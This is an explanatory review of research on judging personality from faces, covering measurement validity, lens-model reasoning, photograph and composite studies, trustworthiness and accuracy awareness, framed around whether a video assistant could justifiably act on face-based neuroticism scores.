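# Personality judgments from faces: how valid they are, and what a conversational AI system would need before acting on them

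## What it means for a personality estimate to be valid

Personality judgment from faces means estimating a person's lasting dispositions from how their face looks, whether in a photograph, on video or in person. People judge strangers this way almost immediately. Viewers need to see a face for only 150 to 200 milliseconds to form much the same impression of its trustworthiness as they would with unlimited time, according to *Face evaluation* (Todorov, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a review of two decades of experiments. AI systems can now also produce personality scores from video of a user's face during a conversation.

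Physiognomy, the reading of character from outward features, goes back at least to a treatise from Aristotle's school. The Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater made it fashionable across Europe from the 1770s. In the nineteenth century, Cesare Lombroso claimed to recognise born criminals by their jaws and ears, and race theorists drew on similar ideas. Scholars now class physiognomy as a pseudoscience.

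Suppose a video assistant is helping someone with a tax form. From the camera image, it scores the user as high in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset easily, so it slows down, adds encouragement, and tells the user that the form is easier than it looks. Several conditions would have to hold for this response to be justified, and any of them can fail while the others hold. The score would have to depend more on the person than on the lighting or the user's mood that afternoon. It would have to agree with a measure of the user's tendency to worry that does not rely on the face. The extra reassurance would have to help worriers, and calm people who get it by mistake should not lose much. The score would also have to give the assistant information it could not get more easily another way, such as by asking.

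### The Big Five and the questionnaire

Neuroticism is one of the Big Five, the standard set of traits for describing personality. The other four are openness (curiosity, originality), conscientiousness (order, persistence), extraversion (sociability, energy) and agreeableness (kindness, consideration). Many researchers score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability.

*Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* points out that researchers found the Big Five traits by applying factor analysis to the words people use to describe one another. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for items that tend to go together. So the Big Five began as a summary of folk psychology, and questionnaires came afterwards.

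People filling in a personality questionnaire rate how well short descriptions fit them. *Vital personality scores and healthy aging* quotes some from a 25-item version: "Gets nervous easily" for neuroticism, "Works until a thing is done" for conscientiousness, and "Outgoing, likes people" for extraversion. The answers for each trait are combined into a score. A score is high or low only relative to other people's, and most people score near the middle, so "a neurotic user" is shorthand for a position on a scale. Someone else can also fill in the questionnaire about the person, as best friends, partners and relatives did in that study.

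### What to check an estimate against

An estimate has to be checked against an independent measure, which psychologists call the criterion. For about thirty years, from the mid-1950s, many psychologists avoided research on accuracy because they saw no way to choose a criterion, or to decide who is right when two people disagree about a third. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder, describes this history and rejects the view that all interpretations of a person are equally good. Funder proposes treating a judgment like any psychological test and seeing whether different kinds of evidence converge. Two checks are whether other people who know the person agree with the judgment, and whether it predicts what the person then does. A judgment that passes both is probably right, though not certain to be.

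In practice, most researchers measure personality by asking people to describe themselves. Vazire and Mehl report in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008) that 70% of the personality-assessment studies in one leading journal's 2003 volume relied on self-report alone. Researchers have decent reasons for this. Self-report is cheap, and nobody else has been present for all of a person's life or has direct access to the person's worries.

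People can fake a questionnaire, and even honest respondents differ in insight and in how much they want to look good. They also compare themselves with different groups, so a moderately tidy person with very tidy colleagues may report being untidy. Self-knowledge is especially poor for prestigious traits. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports finding that people's views of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relationship to reality. People close to them rated them too favorably but ranked them in roughly the right order.

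Friends' ratings therefore add a second view of a person, and recorded behaviour adds a third that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Vazire and Mehl had participants wear a pocket-sized recorder that sampled the sounds of their daily lives over four days. Researchers can use such recordings to count how often someone talks, laughs or argues. Close friends and relatives predicted this behaviour as accurately as the participants themselves did, and each often added information the other lacked. Earlier studies of daily life had found self-ratings more accurate, but they also measured behaviour using the participants' own reports, which biases the comparison towards self-ratings.

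That tilt matters for neuroticism. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people should be the better judges of their own hard-to-observe traits, with neuroticism as the main example, and that others should be the better judges of traits that carry strong approval or disapproval, such as intellect. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* likewise holds that people have better insight into their own emotions than others do. Part of the evidence comes from a study that checked self-ratings against the same people's momentary reports of feeling, so some of the advantage may arise because both measures came from the same person. Still, a microphone cannot pick up a worry that the speaker never voices. For the trait the video assistant is trying to read, self-report is probably the best single criterion available, with a close friend's rating as a useful second.

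### Consensus, reliability, accuracy and usefulness

Papers on faces often report that judgments are "reliable" or that raters "agree", which a hurried reader may mistake for evidence that the judgments are right. There are four different properties to distinguish.

*Consensus* is agreement among judges, and *accuracy* is agreement between a judgment and the criterion. Researchers usually express both as a correlation, r, a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning not at all. In *An Other Perspective on Personality*, Connelly and Ones (2010) pooled 263 samples with 44,178 people, rated by anyone from spouses to strangers. The table gives their average correlations for a single rater, before statistical correction.

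| Trait | Two strangers with each other | Stranger with self-report | Friend with self-report | Family member with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | .23 | .08 | .33 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .40 | .22 | .40 | .48 |
| Openness | .30 | .12 | .37 | .43 |
| Agreeableness | .27 | .09 | .29 | .37 |
| Conscientiousness | .28 | .13 | .38 | .42 |

For every trait, strangers agree with one another more than they agree with the person's self-report. The gap is proportionally widest for emotional stability and agreeableness. These figures do not describe faces alone, because the strangers had seen very different things, such as a photograph, a bedroom or a filmed conversation. But Connelly and Ones found that the match with self-report varied surprisingly little with what the strangers had seen.

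Funder argues that first impressions rest on shared stereotypes and superficial cues, which make judges agree even when they are largely wrong. He and Melinda Blackman showed people between 5 and 30 minutes of videotaped conversation. As viewing time increased, the judges' agreement with the targets' own descriptions rose modestly, from .21 to .27, while their agreement with each other did not change significantly (.24 to .26). Consensus would therefore have been a poor guide to the judges' improvement.

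*Reliability* is how far a measure gives the same result for the same person on another occasion, from another image or with another rater. Todorov and colleagues collected trustworthiness ratings of the same faces from two groups of people more than ten years apart, and the average ratings correlated at .88. The ratings of those pictures were very stable, but this doesn't show whether the trustworthy-looking people were trustworthy, or whether a different picture of each person would have received the same rating. A scoring program that returns the same number whenever it gets the same video frame has this kind of reliability, but the assistant needs a score that also stays consistent when the frame, lighting or day changes.

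Averaging also makes viewers seem to agree more than they do, because the average of many ratings can be highly reliable even when any two raters disagree a great deal. In the same review, viewers' shared response to a face accounts for less than 10% of the meaningful variation in individual trustworthiness judgments. Most of the rest reflects the particular viewer, or that viewer's reaction to a particular face.

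*Usefulness* depends on the purpose of an estimate, and closer agreement with self-report does not always make an estimate more useful. Connelly and Ones found that one other person's rating of a student's conscientiousness predicted academic achievement at .41, compared with .25 and .18 for self-ratings in two earlier meta-analyses. In *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality*, a study of 97 people and 291 raters, ratings from acquaintances who knew a person only outside work predicted that person's job performance better than self-ratings did. An outside rating that differs from self-report may therefore be more useful for some purposes. Conversely, the assistant could measure neuroticism perfectly and still not help worriers by giving them extra encouragement, if they find it patronising. Testing whether the encouragement helps requires a trial with users, one of several formal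 kinds of validity evidence, rather than a correlation with a questionnaire.

### When every observer agrees and every observer is wrong

Psychologists use *apparent personality* to mean the traits that observers attribute to a person, whether or not the person has them. *Self-reported personality* means the traits measured by a questionnaire that people answer about themselves. Todorov and colleagues similarly distinguish between attributes that people read *from* a face, such as age, and those they read *into* it, such as trustworthiness.

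Sutherland, Rowley and colleagues (2015), in *Personality judgments from everyday images of faces*, had ten people rate all of 1,000 varied photographs from the internet on each Big Five trait. For neuroticism, the ten raters together reached a reliability of .76. Averaging raises reliability, and the standard formula for that effect implies a correlation of only about .24 between any two raters, close to the figure for strangers in the table. The raters agreed mostly because they responded similarly to how approachable a face looked, with smiling as a main cue. Faces that looked approachable also looked emotionally stable, at a correlation of .85.

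A calm man could look anxious in a passport photograph. Suppose the rules forbid him to smile, the flash makes him tense his eyes, and years of squinting at screens have left a crease between his brows. Ten viewers all rate him as anxious. His questionnaire, however, places him among the calmest tenth of the population, his wife gives him the same score, and his colleagues remember him staying calm during a fire alarm. The viewers' shared rating describes how he looks to them in the photograph, but it is wrong about the man. A program trained on their ratings would repeat the mistake, and would still appear excellent if its makers tested it against the ratings of ten more viewers.

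### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model shows how this can happen. A judge can't see neuroticism itself and has to infer it from visible cues, which serve as the lens.

A trait may show in a cue. For example, people who worry a lot may frown slightly more than others. The correlation between the trait and the cue is the *cue validity*. A judge may then take the cue as a sign of the trait, and the correlation between the cue and the judgment is the *cue utilisation*. Judgments can be accurate only if judges use cues that are correlated with the trait.

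With one cue and no other connection between trait and judgment, accuracy is the correlation between trait and cue multiplied by the correlation between cue and judgment. If frowning correlates with neuroticism at .20 and judges' ratings correlate with frowning at .60, accuracy is .20 × .60 = .12. If frowning is unrelated to neuroticism, accuracy is zero, but two judges whose ratings each correlate with frowning at .60 will still correlate with each other at .60 × .60 = .36. Consensus is much easier to get than accuracy because it depends only on the link between cue and judgment.

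Raters can agree about a trait without judging it accurately. In *How to know who you are through your short video selfies?*, Dong and Xie (2023) gave a 20-item Big Five questionnaire to 177 users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Two psychology students who did not know the users browsed their clips and rated each user's personality. For neuroticism, the students agreed with each other at .34, but their averaged ratings correlated with the users' self-reports at only -.06.

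The cues the students relied on may explain this. They saw more neuroticism in people who faced the camera (.14) and less in people who performed instead of showing ordinary life (-.14), but neither cue had a statistically significant link with self-reported neuroticism. Users who reported more neuroticism did, however, retouch their images less (-.20) and use fewer video effects (-.13). Across all 17 cues, how much the students relied on a cue was almost unrelated to how informative it was (-.01).

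For extraversion that match was .70, yet accuracy reached only .16 because even the informative cues were weak. Two student observers are a weak basis for general conclusions, and the clips contained much more than faces. The neuroticism questionnaire had only moderate reliability (.66), which would shrink any true correlation by about a fifth, but that is not enough to reduce good accuracy to none.

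Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model splits the two links into four steps. The person must do something relevant to the trait, the judge must be in a position to observe it, and the judge must then notice it and interpret it correctly. Most attempts to improve judges, human or machine, work on the last step. The first step may be harder for the assistant, because a worrier filling in a tax form on camera has few occasions to behave differently from other people who dislike tax forms. A user who looks tense may be having a bad afternoon, and the assistant could respond to the tension without concluding anything about the user's personality.

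In the W. W. Norton chapter, Funder cites studies in which people judged traits such as dominance better than chance from a glance at a face, and concludes that faces hold far more information about personality than psychologists used to think. Better than chance is a low standard, though, and a lay reader can't tell from a correlation alone how far a result exceeds it.

### From a correlation to a chance of being right

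One way to make r concrete is to take two people at random and ask how often an estimate puts them in the right order. If the estimate and the criterion together follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, the probability is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see where this comes from, subtract the second person's two scores from the first person's. The difference in estimates and the difference in questionnaire scores correlate at the same r as the scores themselves, and the order is right whenever the two differences have the same sign. Plot many such pairs of differences as points. With r = 0 they form a round cloud, and half of it falls in the two quarters of the plot where the signs match. As r rises the cloud stretches along the diagonal, and those two quarters gain a share of arcsin(r)/π.

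One algorithm trained on photographs had an average correlation of r = .24 across traits. The arcsine of .24 is about .242, and dividing by π gives .077. Adding .5, the rate expected from guessing, gives about .58, so the algorithm orders about 58% of pairs correctly.

The same formula converts the earlier correlations into the percentage of pairs that a rater puts in the same order as the self-reports. For emotional stability, a stranger's ratings, at .08, match the self-reports on 52% to 53% of pairs. A friend's, at .33, match on 61%, and a family member's, at .43, match on 64%. Matching on 90% would take a correlation of about .95, which nobody comes near, partly because the questionnaire is itself an imperfect measure. So 58% is poor in absolute terms but not very far below a friend's 61%.

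Some textbooks use a more generous conversion. In the Norton chapter, a correlation of .30 becomes 65 correct high-or-low judgments out of 100, "about twice as likely to be right as wrong". That conversion suits traits that have only two values, high and low. For a continuous trait, with both measures split at the median, the arcsine formula applies again and gives 60 out of 100, or three right for every two wrong.

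The assistant acts on one user with an extreme score rather than ranking pairs. Suppose a user's estimated neuroticism is 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is in the top 7% of estimates. With r = .24, the best guess for the user's actual neuroticism is only .24 × 1.5 = .36 standard deviations above average. About 36 in 100 users with that score would be less neurotic than the average person. If the assistant's estimates were no more accurate than the strangers' (r = .08), the number would be about 45.

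## Experiments in which people judge strangers from photographs

In the standard experiment, researchers photograph volunteers, usually with a neutral expression against a plain background, and give them a personality questionnaire. Strangers then rate the person in each photograph on the same traits, and the researchers correlate these ratings with the questionnaire scores. The raters have no voice, movement or conversation to go on, so any accuracy has to come from how people look in the picture.

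Psychologists have run many versions of this experiment, and the results differ on which traits people can read. *Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces* (Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reviews the earlier work and adds two large experiments. It reports that "almost every study found a different pattern of results". Extraversion was the only trait that people judged accurately with any regularity.

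### Studies that found some accuracy

Penton-Voak, Pound and colleagues (2006), in *Personality judgments from natural and composite facial images*, photographed 146 men and 148 women and compared raters' judgments of their personalities with their self-reports. People who described themselves as extraverted looked more extraverted to the raters. The raters were also somewhat accurate about emotional stability and openness, but only for men.

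The results for men call for caution because testing five traits separately in men and women gives ten chances of a positive result. If faces held no information about personality and each test had the usual 5% false-positive rate, at least one of ten independent tests would come out positive about 40% of the time (1 − .95¹⁰). The extraversion result is less likely to be a false positive because it did not depend on splitting the sample by sex and other researchers also found it.

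Borkenau and colleagues (2009) showed people faces for only 50 milliseconds each. Their impressions were significantly linked with self-reports for only one Big Five trait, extraversion. The people photographed could choose their own expressions. The samples of raters were very small, at 24 and 7 people, according to Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2020), in *The Accuracy and Meta-Accuracy of Personality Impressions from Faces*, an early draft of the 2024 paper.

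The most favourable results come from photographs that show much more than a face. In *Personality judgments based on physical appearance*, Naumann and colleagues (2009) used full-body pictures and checked ratings of ten traits against reports from the people themselves and from their peers. When the researchers fixed the pose and expression, observers were accurate on three traits: extraversion, self-esteem and religiosity. When people chose their own pose and expression, observers were accurate on almost all ten. Clothing style, posture and facial expression all carried useful information. Jaeger and colleagues give the correlation for extraversion as .29, which by the pair-ordering formula would mean ranking about 59% of pairs correctly.

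Other researchers used similar methods and got different results. Ames and colleagues (2010), with 25 raters and 21 people photographed, found no accuracy in judgments of extraversion, and neither did Shevlin and colleagues (2003). The table shows which studies found a statistically significant link, however small, for extraversion and for emotional stability.

| Study | Extraversion | Emotional stability |
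|---|---|---|
| Shevlin and colleagues (2003) | no | no |
| Penton-Voak and colleagues (2006) | yes | men only |
| Borkenau and colleagues (2009) | yes | no |
| Naumann and colleagues (2009), fixed pose | yes | no |
| Ames and colleagues (2010) | no | yes |

Nestler and colleagues (2012) then found accuracy for emotional stability in only one of their studies, which used photographs of women. Penton-Voak's group had found no such accuracy for women. These inconsistent results could reflect a real but weak signal or chance alone, and distinguishing between the two would require more faces and more raters.

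### Two larger experiments with neutral faces

For their first experiment, Jaeger and colleagues recruited 223 psychology students at a Dutch university. The photographs showed 140 women, all students at a German university, with neutral expressions, standard lighting and a white background. The women had completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. Each rater saw 20 of the women and scored them from 1 to 5 on all five traits, with a short description of the trait on the screen. Raters in earlier studies may not have tried very hard, so the researchers promised a €50 voucher to the most accurate rater.

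The raters showed no sign of accuracy. When one woman's self-reported score was one point higher than another's on the five-point scale, raters scored her an average of 0.011 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.060. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.068 points. The relationship was not statistically significant for any of the five traits separately, including extraversion.

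About 32 people judged each face, so the researchers also averaged the ratings for each face and correlated the averages with self-report. The correlations were .09 for conscientiousness, .04 for emotional stability, −.01 for openness, −.07 for agreeableness and −.08 for extraversion. With 140 faces, each has a margin of error of about ±.17, so the true correlation for emotional stability could still be .15 or even .20. The extraversion result is harder to reconcile with earlier work, because its interval of about −.24 to .09 excludes the .29 from the full-body photographs.

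The second experiment used an easier task, in which 423 American raters, recruited online, saw two faces at a time and picked the more extraverted person. The researchers chose extraversion because earlier studies had found that people judged it most accurately. They built 1,260 pairs from photographs of 140 men and 140 women, leaving out pairs in which both people had the same questionnaire score. Each rater judged 90 pairs, and the researchers again offered a prize for the greatest accuracy.

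The raters chose correctly 51.1% of the time. Over 90 pairs, that is one more correct answer than guessing would give on average. That accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about .035, if the pair-ordering formula holds here.

Whether 51.1% differs from chance depends on the statistical method. By the conventional test, pure guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50% in 4.9% of such experiments (p = .049), just under the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses account for the same data, and it favoured pure guessing by 28 to 1.

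The two figures can differ this much because the approximation behind the Bayes factor penalises a hypothesis for each extra quantity it estimates, and the penalty grows with the number of observations. There were 423 × 90 = 38,070 choices, and the penalty is the natural logarithm of that number, 10.55. Allowing accuracy to differ from 50% improves the fit by about 3.87. The Bayes factor is e raised to half the difference between the penalty and the improvement, or e^3.34, which is about 28. But this calculation counts every choice as a separate observation, though many concern the same pair of faces. Counting only the 1,260 pairs gives a Bayes factor of about 5. The statistical case that accuracy is exactly 50% is therefore weaker than 28 to 1 suggests, although an accuracy of 51.1% would have little practical use anyway.

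More persuasively, the raters did no better on the pairs that differed most in extraversion, though the differences ranged from 0.12 to 3.12 points on the five-point scale. If faces carried even a weak signal, strong extraverts paired with strong introverts should have been the easiest to tell apart. The raters' confidence did not track their accuracy either.

Both experiments relied on self-reported personality, so people's flattering views of themselves could have hidden real accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues think this unlikely to matter much, because the raters failed even on extraversion and openness, where people have less reason to flatter themselves, and because earlier studies that used friends' or relatives' ratings were just as inconsistent. The neutral expressions limit the conclusions more, since smiling is one of the few ways a photograph might show extraversion. The results are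 strong evidence against reading personality from a face at rest, at least among young Western adults, but much weaker evidence against reading it from how people choose to present themselves.

### Why the results differ

Small samples account for some of the disagreement. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to exceed about 2/√N, where N is the number of people photographed. That threshold is about .12 for the 294 people in Penton-Voak and colleagues' study, .28 for 50 people, and .44 for the 21 in Ames's study. If the true correlation is .10, a study of 21 people will usually miss it, and the result can be significant only if chance inflates the correlation more than fourfold. Researchers are also more likely to write up positive results, and journals to publish them, so the published record probably overstates accuracy.

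Averaging, which makes raters seem to agree more than they do, can also make them look more accurate. Say that one rater's judgments correlate with the trait at r, and that any two raters' judgments correlate with each other at c. The average of k raters then correlates with the trait at

r / √(c + (1 − c)/k)

If a single rater's judgments correlate .10 with the trait (r) and two raters' judgments correlate .20 with each other (c), the average of 30 raters' judgments correlates .21 with the trait. Averaging doesn't make any individual a better judge, but a reader who compares a paper that reports .10 with one that reports .21 may think that one group of raters was twice as perceptive. Borkenau's and Naumann's groups both analysed averaged ratings. Averaging can't explain Jaeger and colleagues' null result, though, because their averaged ratings did no better than single ones.

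Accuracy may also depend on what else the photograph shows, such as expression, hair and clothes. These are partly a person's own choices, so they probably have something to do with personality. Researchers who let people choose their own expression, or who used profile photographs and selfies, mostly found some accuracy for extraversion. But results don't consistently follow the type of photograph. One team found no accuracy for any Big Five trait in social media profile photographs, and several others reported accuracy with neutral faces on plain backgrounds.

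Tight control over the pictures also has a drawback. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* includes a critique of first-impressions research. The critics welcome the field's shared photograph databases and large replications but worry about validity, because researchers use a narrow range of faces, restrict how participants can respond, and pay little attention to context. A result can replicate well under those conditions without showing much about how people judge one another in ordinary life.

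### Blended faces

Some of the better-known positive findings come from a different method, in which researchers blend photographs of the people who scored highest on a trait into one composite face and do the same for the lowest scorers. Raters then compare the two composites or rate each of them. In *Using composite images to assess accuracy in personality attribution to faces*, Little and Perrett (2007) found that judges did better than chance, particularly for conscientiousness and extraversion. In *Internal facial features are signals of personality and health*, Kramer and Ward covered the hair and outline of composites made from women's faces, and raters could still tell high from low on four of the Big Five traits. When Penton-Voak and colleagues made composites from their own set of photographs, ratings differed between the high and low composites for agreeableness and extraversion,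 and for emotional stability in men, even after allowing for attractiveness.

Blending faces into composites makes small differences between groups much easier to see. For example, people high and low in a trait might differ by a fifth of a standard deviation in how far the corners of the mouth turn up. If you compare one person from each group, the person from the high group will have the more upturned mouth 56% of the time. If you compare blends of fifteen faces from each group, the figure rises to 71%, because blending averages away most of the variation between individuals. People outside the laboratory see individual faces, in which such differences are harder to detect.

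Blending faces can also produce a result by chance. Two composites of fifteen faces will differ visibly even if the trait is unrelated to faces, and a hundred raters who see the same two composites will tend to react to the same difference. If that difference happens to lead them to the correct answer, their judgments look like a hundred separate confirmations but are closer to one lucky guess. Composite studies can suggest that a trait is associated with some average difference in faces, but they are poor evidence that anyone can judge the trait from a particular person's face.

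### Different photographs of the same person

All of these experiments treat a photograph as if it stood for the person. In a review of research on social judgments from faces, Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015) argue that this is a mistake and describe two experiments that show why.

Jenkins and colleagues (2011) collected 20 pictures of each of 20 Dutch celebrities and asked British participants who did not recognise them to rate the attractiveness of each picture. Ratings varied about as much between pictures of the same celebrity as between different celebrities. For any two celebrities, the researchers could have picked a pair of photographs in which either one was rated more attractive.

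Todorov and Porter (2014) took their pictures from a database built for face-recognition research, whose volunteers had posed on several occasions without instructions about their expression. They used only well-lit, front-facing pictures. Across seven kinds of judgment, ratings varied at least as much between pictures of the same person as between different people. For example, the person who looked least extraverted on average looked more extraverted in one picture than the person who looked most extraverted on average did in another. Much of this variation was due to differences in smiling.

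If ratings vary as much within people as between them, ratings of two photographs of the same person correlate at only about .50. Suppose someone's typical look, averaged over many pictures, correlates with a trait at .30. If the differences between pictures are unrelated to the trait, a single picture would correlate with it at only about .21 (.30 × √.50). The video assistant would lose accuracy in the same way if it scored a single frame. More frames would help only if they showed the user on different days and in different moods.

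People also choose their pictures to suit the purpose. Todorov and Porter's participants preferred different photographs of the same person for a political campaign and for a dating website. This is a problem for any study that takes its photographs from the internet. If users of a dating site pick pictures that convey what they want others to know, accurate raters may be judging from the choice of picture rather than from the face. Todorov, Olivola and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which researchers compared photographs of America's most wanted criminals with photographs of Nobel Peace Prize winners. Raters could tell the two groups apart better than chance, but the photographs came from very different sources.

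For *Do Social Judgements Made From Facial Photographs Predict Those Made In-Person?*, Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took passport-style photographs of nearly 700 students at an Australian university, who then met one another in three-minute speed dates. Strangers rated the photographs, and the researchers compared these ratings with the ones the students had given their dates. Attractiveness ratings from the photographs explained about 11% of the variation in the in-person ratings. Lee and colleagues conclude that attractiveness ratings partly reflect the person, contrary to how others have read Jenkins's result.

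The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem. Lee and colleagues used one photograph per person, taken under fixed conditions, so they could not measure variation between photographs of the same person. Some people can be better-looking than others on average even though everyone has good and bad photographs.

The match was much weaker for personality. Women who looked extraverted in their photographs also seemed somewhat extraverted to their dates, but this explained only about 3% of the variation, and there was no significant match for men. Ratings of how anxious, kind or organised someone looked did not predict their dates' ratings for either sex. Even the match for women may have come from looks, because raters' scores for women's attractiveness and extraversion correlated at .57. These results don't test accuracy directly, since nobody measured the students' actual traits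 for the comparison. They do suggest that a few minutes of conversation override most of the impression a photograph gives.

### Trustworthiness

Researchers have studied trustworthiness in faces far more than most traits. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) reports two meta-analyses. In the first, perceived and actual trustworthiness correlated at .14 across faces, enough to rank about 54% or 55% of pairs of faces correctly. The second tested whether the people judging did better than chance, and the pooled effect was .27. The two effects measure different things, so the .27 is not a correlation between perceived and actual trustworthiness across faces.

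Accuracy depended on what "trustworthy" meant. People were better at judging aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than agreeableness, criminality, honesty, or whether someone would return money in an economic game. Of these, only agreeableness is a Big Five trait, so even the modest pooled figures probably overstate how accurately people judge the Big Five.

The evidence is also more limited than one would expect from the number of studies. Jaeger and colleagues point out that about a third of the effects came from the same three sets of photographs, so any quirk of those pictures would affect many of the results. Most of the studies were Western. Foo and colleagues themselves judge that accuracy this modest is "unlikely to be of practical utility".

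### The "kernel of truth" dispute

Some researchers think that facial impressions hold a "kernel of truth", a small amount of real information that deserves an explanation. Researchers debated this view in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2015. Olivola and colleagues had urged people to fight "face-ism", their term for judging others by their faces. Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and de Neys (2015) responded with a letter, *Face-ism and kernels of truth in facial inferences*, and Todorov, Funk and Olivola (2015) replied directly after it in *Response to Bonnefon et al. Limited 'kernels of truth' in facial inferences*.

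Researchers who think there is a kernel of truth in judgments from faces rely heavily on the trust game. In one version, an investor has $10 and sees a photograph of a stranger. The investor can keep the money or send it to the stranger, who then receives $30 and decides whether to split it equally or keep it all. Researchers can check the investor's judgment against the stranger's actual decision, so they don't need a questionnaire. They can also use photographs that the strangers didn't pick to make an impression. In several such experiments, investors did better than chance at choosing whom to trust.

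However, they did only slightly better, rarely getting more than 55% of decisions right, against 50% for guessing. In one set of experiments, investors had this advantage only when the researchers cropped out hair and clothing, leaving the inner features of the face. The advantage also disappeared when investors rated how trustworthy people looked instead of deciding whether to send money. Bonnefon and his co-authors have acknowledged all of this. The effect of cropping is odd because clothing helped in Naumann and colleagues' results. Perhaps clothes are a fair guide to some traits but a distraction when judging whether a stranger will share $30.

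Sceptics reply that a correlation between looks and behaviour need not mean that the face signals anything. Todorov, Olivola and colleagues note, for example, that companies whose chief executives look competent tend to be more profitable. Later work found that these companies were already more profitable when they hired those executives, and the link disappears after allowing for past profits. A judgment from a face might also become accurate because of how others treat the person. If people wrongly distrust a man who looks threatening, years of hostile encounters may make him less cooperative.

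Bonnefon and his co-authors have since found a weak point in that last argument. If people agree about who looks untrustworthy, and make those people less trustworthy by treating them badly, then looks do predict trustworthiness. A sceptic can therefore use the argument to explain accuracy, but cannot also deny that the accuracy exists. Bonnefon and his co-authors also object that researchers treat a handful of studies as conclusive when they show prejudice but as flimsy when they show accuracy.

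If people's looks shaped their character by affecting how others treat them, as the self-fulfilling account holds, unrelated people who look alike should have similar personalities. Jaeger and colleagues report that studies of such lookalikes have found little sign of this, which weakens the case for one possible source of accuracy in face judgments. Researchers have also proposed that particular features are reliable signs of personality, most famously the ratio of a face's width to its height, but many of the reported links failed to replicate in larger samples.

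The two camps now largely agree on the size of the effect. Sutherland and Young (2022) describe trait impressions from faces as having "at best only limited accuracy", and Over and Cook, in another recent review, call them "rarely accurate". Bonnefon and his co-authors agree that the accuracy is quite limited, and defend it mainly for its theoretical interest. Accuracy of 52% rather than 50% could matter a great deal to someone studying how human cooperation evolved, but for someone deciding how to treat a particular stranger, it matters more whether looking at the face improves on what they already know.

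The sceptics' best evidence concerns that practical question. Olivola and Todorov (2010) showed people photographs of American politicians and had them guess each one's party. They varied the share of Republicans from 10% to 90% between groups of participants and told half the participants the share in advance. Anyone told that 90% were Republicans could have scored 90% by answering "Republican" every time. Participants instead let the faces influence their guesses and did far worse. They beat that strategy only when the parties were evenly split. Everyday judgments seldom have such even odds, but Jaeger and colleagues' second experiment had them by design, because participants chose between two people, one of whom was always the more extraverted.

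## Whether people know when their impressions are right

A poor judge of faces could still be useful if she knew which of her impressions to trust. Suppose she is right about 52% of strangers overall, but can pick out a tenth of them about whom she is right 70% of the time. She could act on those impressions and ignore the rest, which are only guesses. The video assistant could likewise change its behaviour only when it had good reason to trust its score.

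Psychologists call the ability to tell when one's impressions are right *accuracy awareness*. Jaeger and colleagues call it meta-accuracy in their 2020 draft, but that term usually refers to how well people know what others think of them, as in Tsankova and Tair's *Meta-Accuracy of Very First Impressions* (2021).

### Ratings and bets

Jaeger and colleagues measured confidence in both of their experiments with neutral faces. In the first, raters gave their confidence from 1 to 9 after each trait judgment, and the researchers promised a second voucher to the person whose confidence best tracked accuracy. A typical rater's confidence ranged from about 3 to 8, so it varied enough that it could have tracked accuracy.

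When a rater felt surer than usual, her ratings followed the women's self-reports no more closely than when she felt unsure (an interaction of −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.051 to 0.043). The researchers calculated that they would probably detect an effect of 0.016, but the width of the interval suggests the test was less sensitive than that. Even an effect at the top of the interval would matter little in practice. If the effect were that large, and a rater's confidence were one standard deviation above her average, a one-point difference between two women's self-reports would go with a difference of about 0.05 points in her ratings.

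The more confident raters were also not better judges (r = −.02). Raters did not measurably differ in accuracy, so a correlation with confidence was almost impossible to find. Accuracy did differ from face to face, perhaps because some women happen to look the way they describe themselves. Across faces, the correlation between accuracy and confidence was .13. This was not significant, but the Bayes factor favoured "no link" by only 1.6 to 1, which is hardly evidence either way.

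In the second experiment, raters chose the more extraverted person in each pair, then either kept 10 coins or bet them, doubling them if the choice was right and losing them if it was wrong. Raters bet on 56% of pairs, and they were no more likely to bet when they had chosen correctly. Raters who bet more often were no more accurate (r = .03), and pairs that were bet on more often were no easier to judge (r = .04). Raters were more confident about pairs of women than about other pairs, but no more accurate.

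Bets are an imperfect measure of confidence. A rater who picks the likelier of two faces should think she has at least an even chance of being right, so she should not expect to lose money on average by betting. Declining to bet can therefore reflect a dislike of risk as well as doubt. The researchers also excluded 63 people who always or never bet. They had not planned this in advance, though including those people gave similar results.

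Raters finished with 912.6 coins on average, a statistically significant increase over the 900 expected from random betting on pure guesses, but almost all of the surplus reflects their slight accuracy rather than accuracy awareness. Because they were right 51.1% of the time, they would have earned an average of 0.22 coins per bet even if they had chosen when to bet at random. The people in this analysis placed about 49 bets each, so this accounts for roughly 11 of the 12.6 extra coins.

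At the end, the researchers reminded raters that guessing would get about half the pairs right and asked how many they had judged correctly. The average estimate was 63%, but the actual figure was 51%. Of the raters, 84% overestimated their accuracy and 14% underestimated it. In surveys, many people also say they can judge personality from faces. In one that Jaeger and colleagues cite, 69% of American respondents and 47% of Japanese respondents said they could tell how kind someone is from the face. In other research, about half of Dutch students and American online workers thought they could learn something about a stranger's personality from a passport photograph.

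### Larger errors with greater confidence

In an exploratory analysis of their first experiment, Jaeger and colleagues measured how far each rating fell from the rated woman's own score. Ratings were off by an average of 1.09 points on the five-point scale, and by more when raters were more confident. This result appears in the 2020 draft but not in the main text of the published paper.

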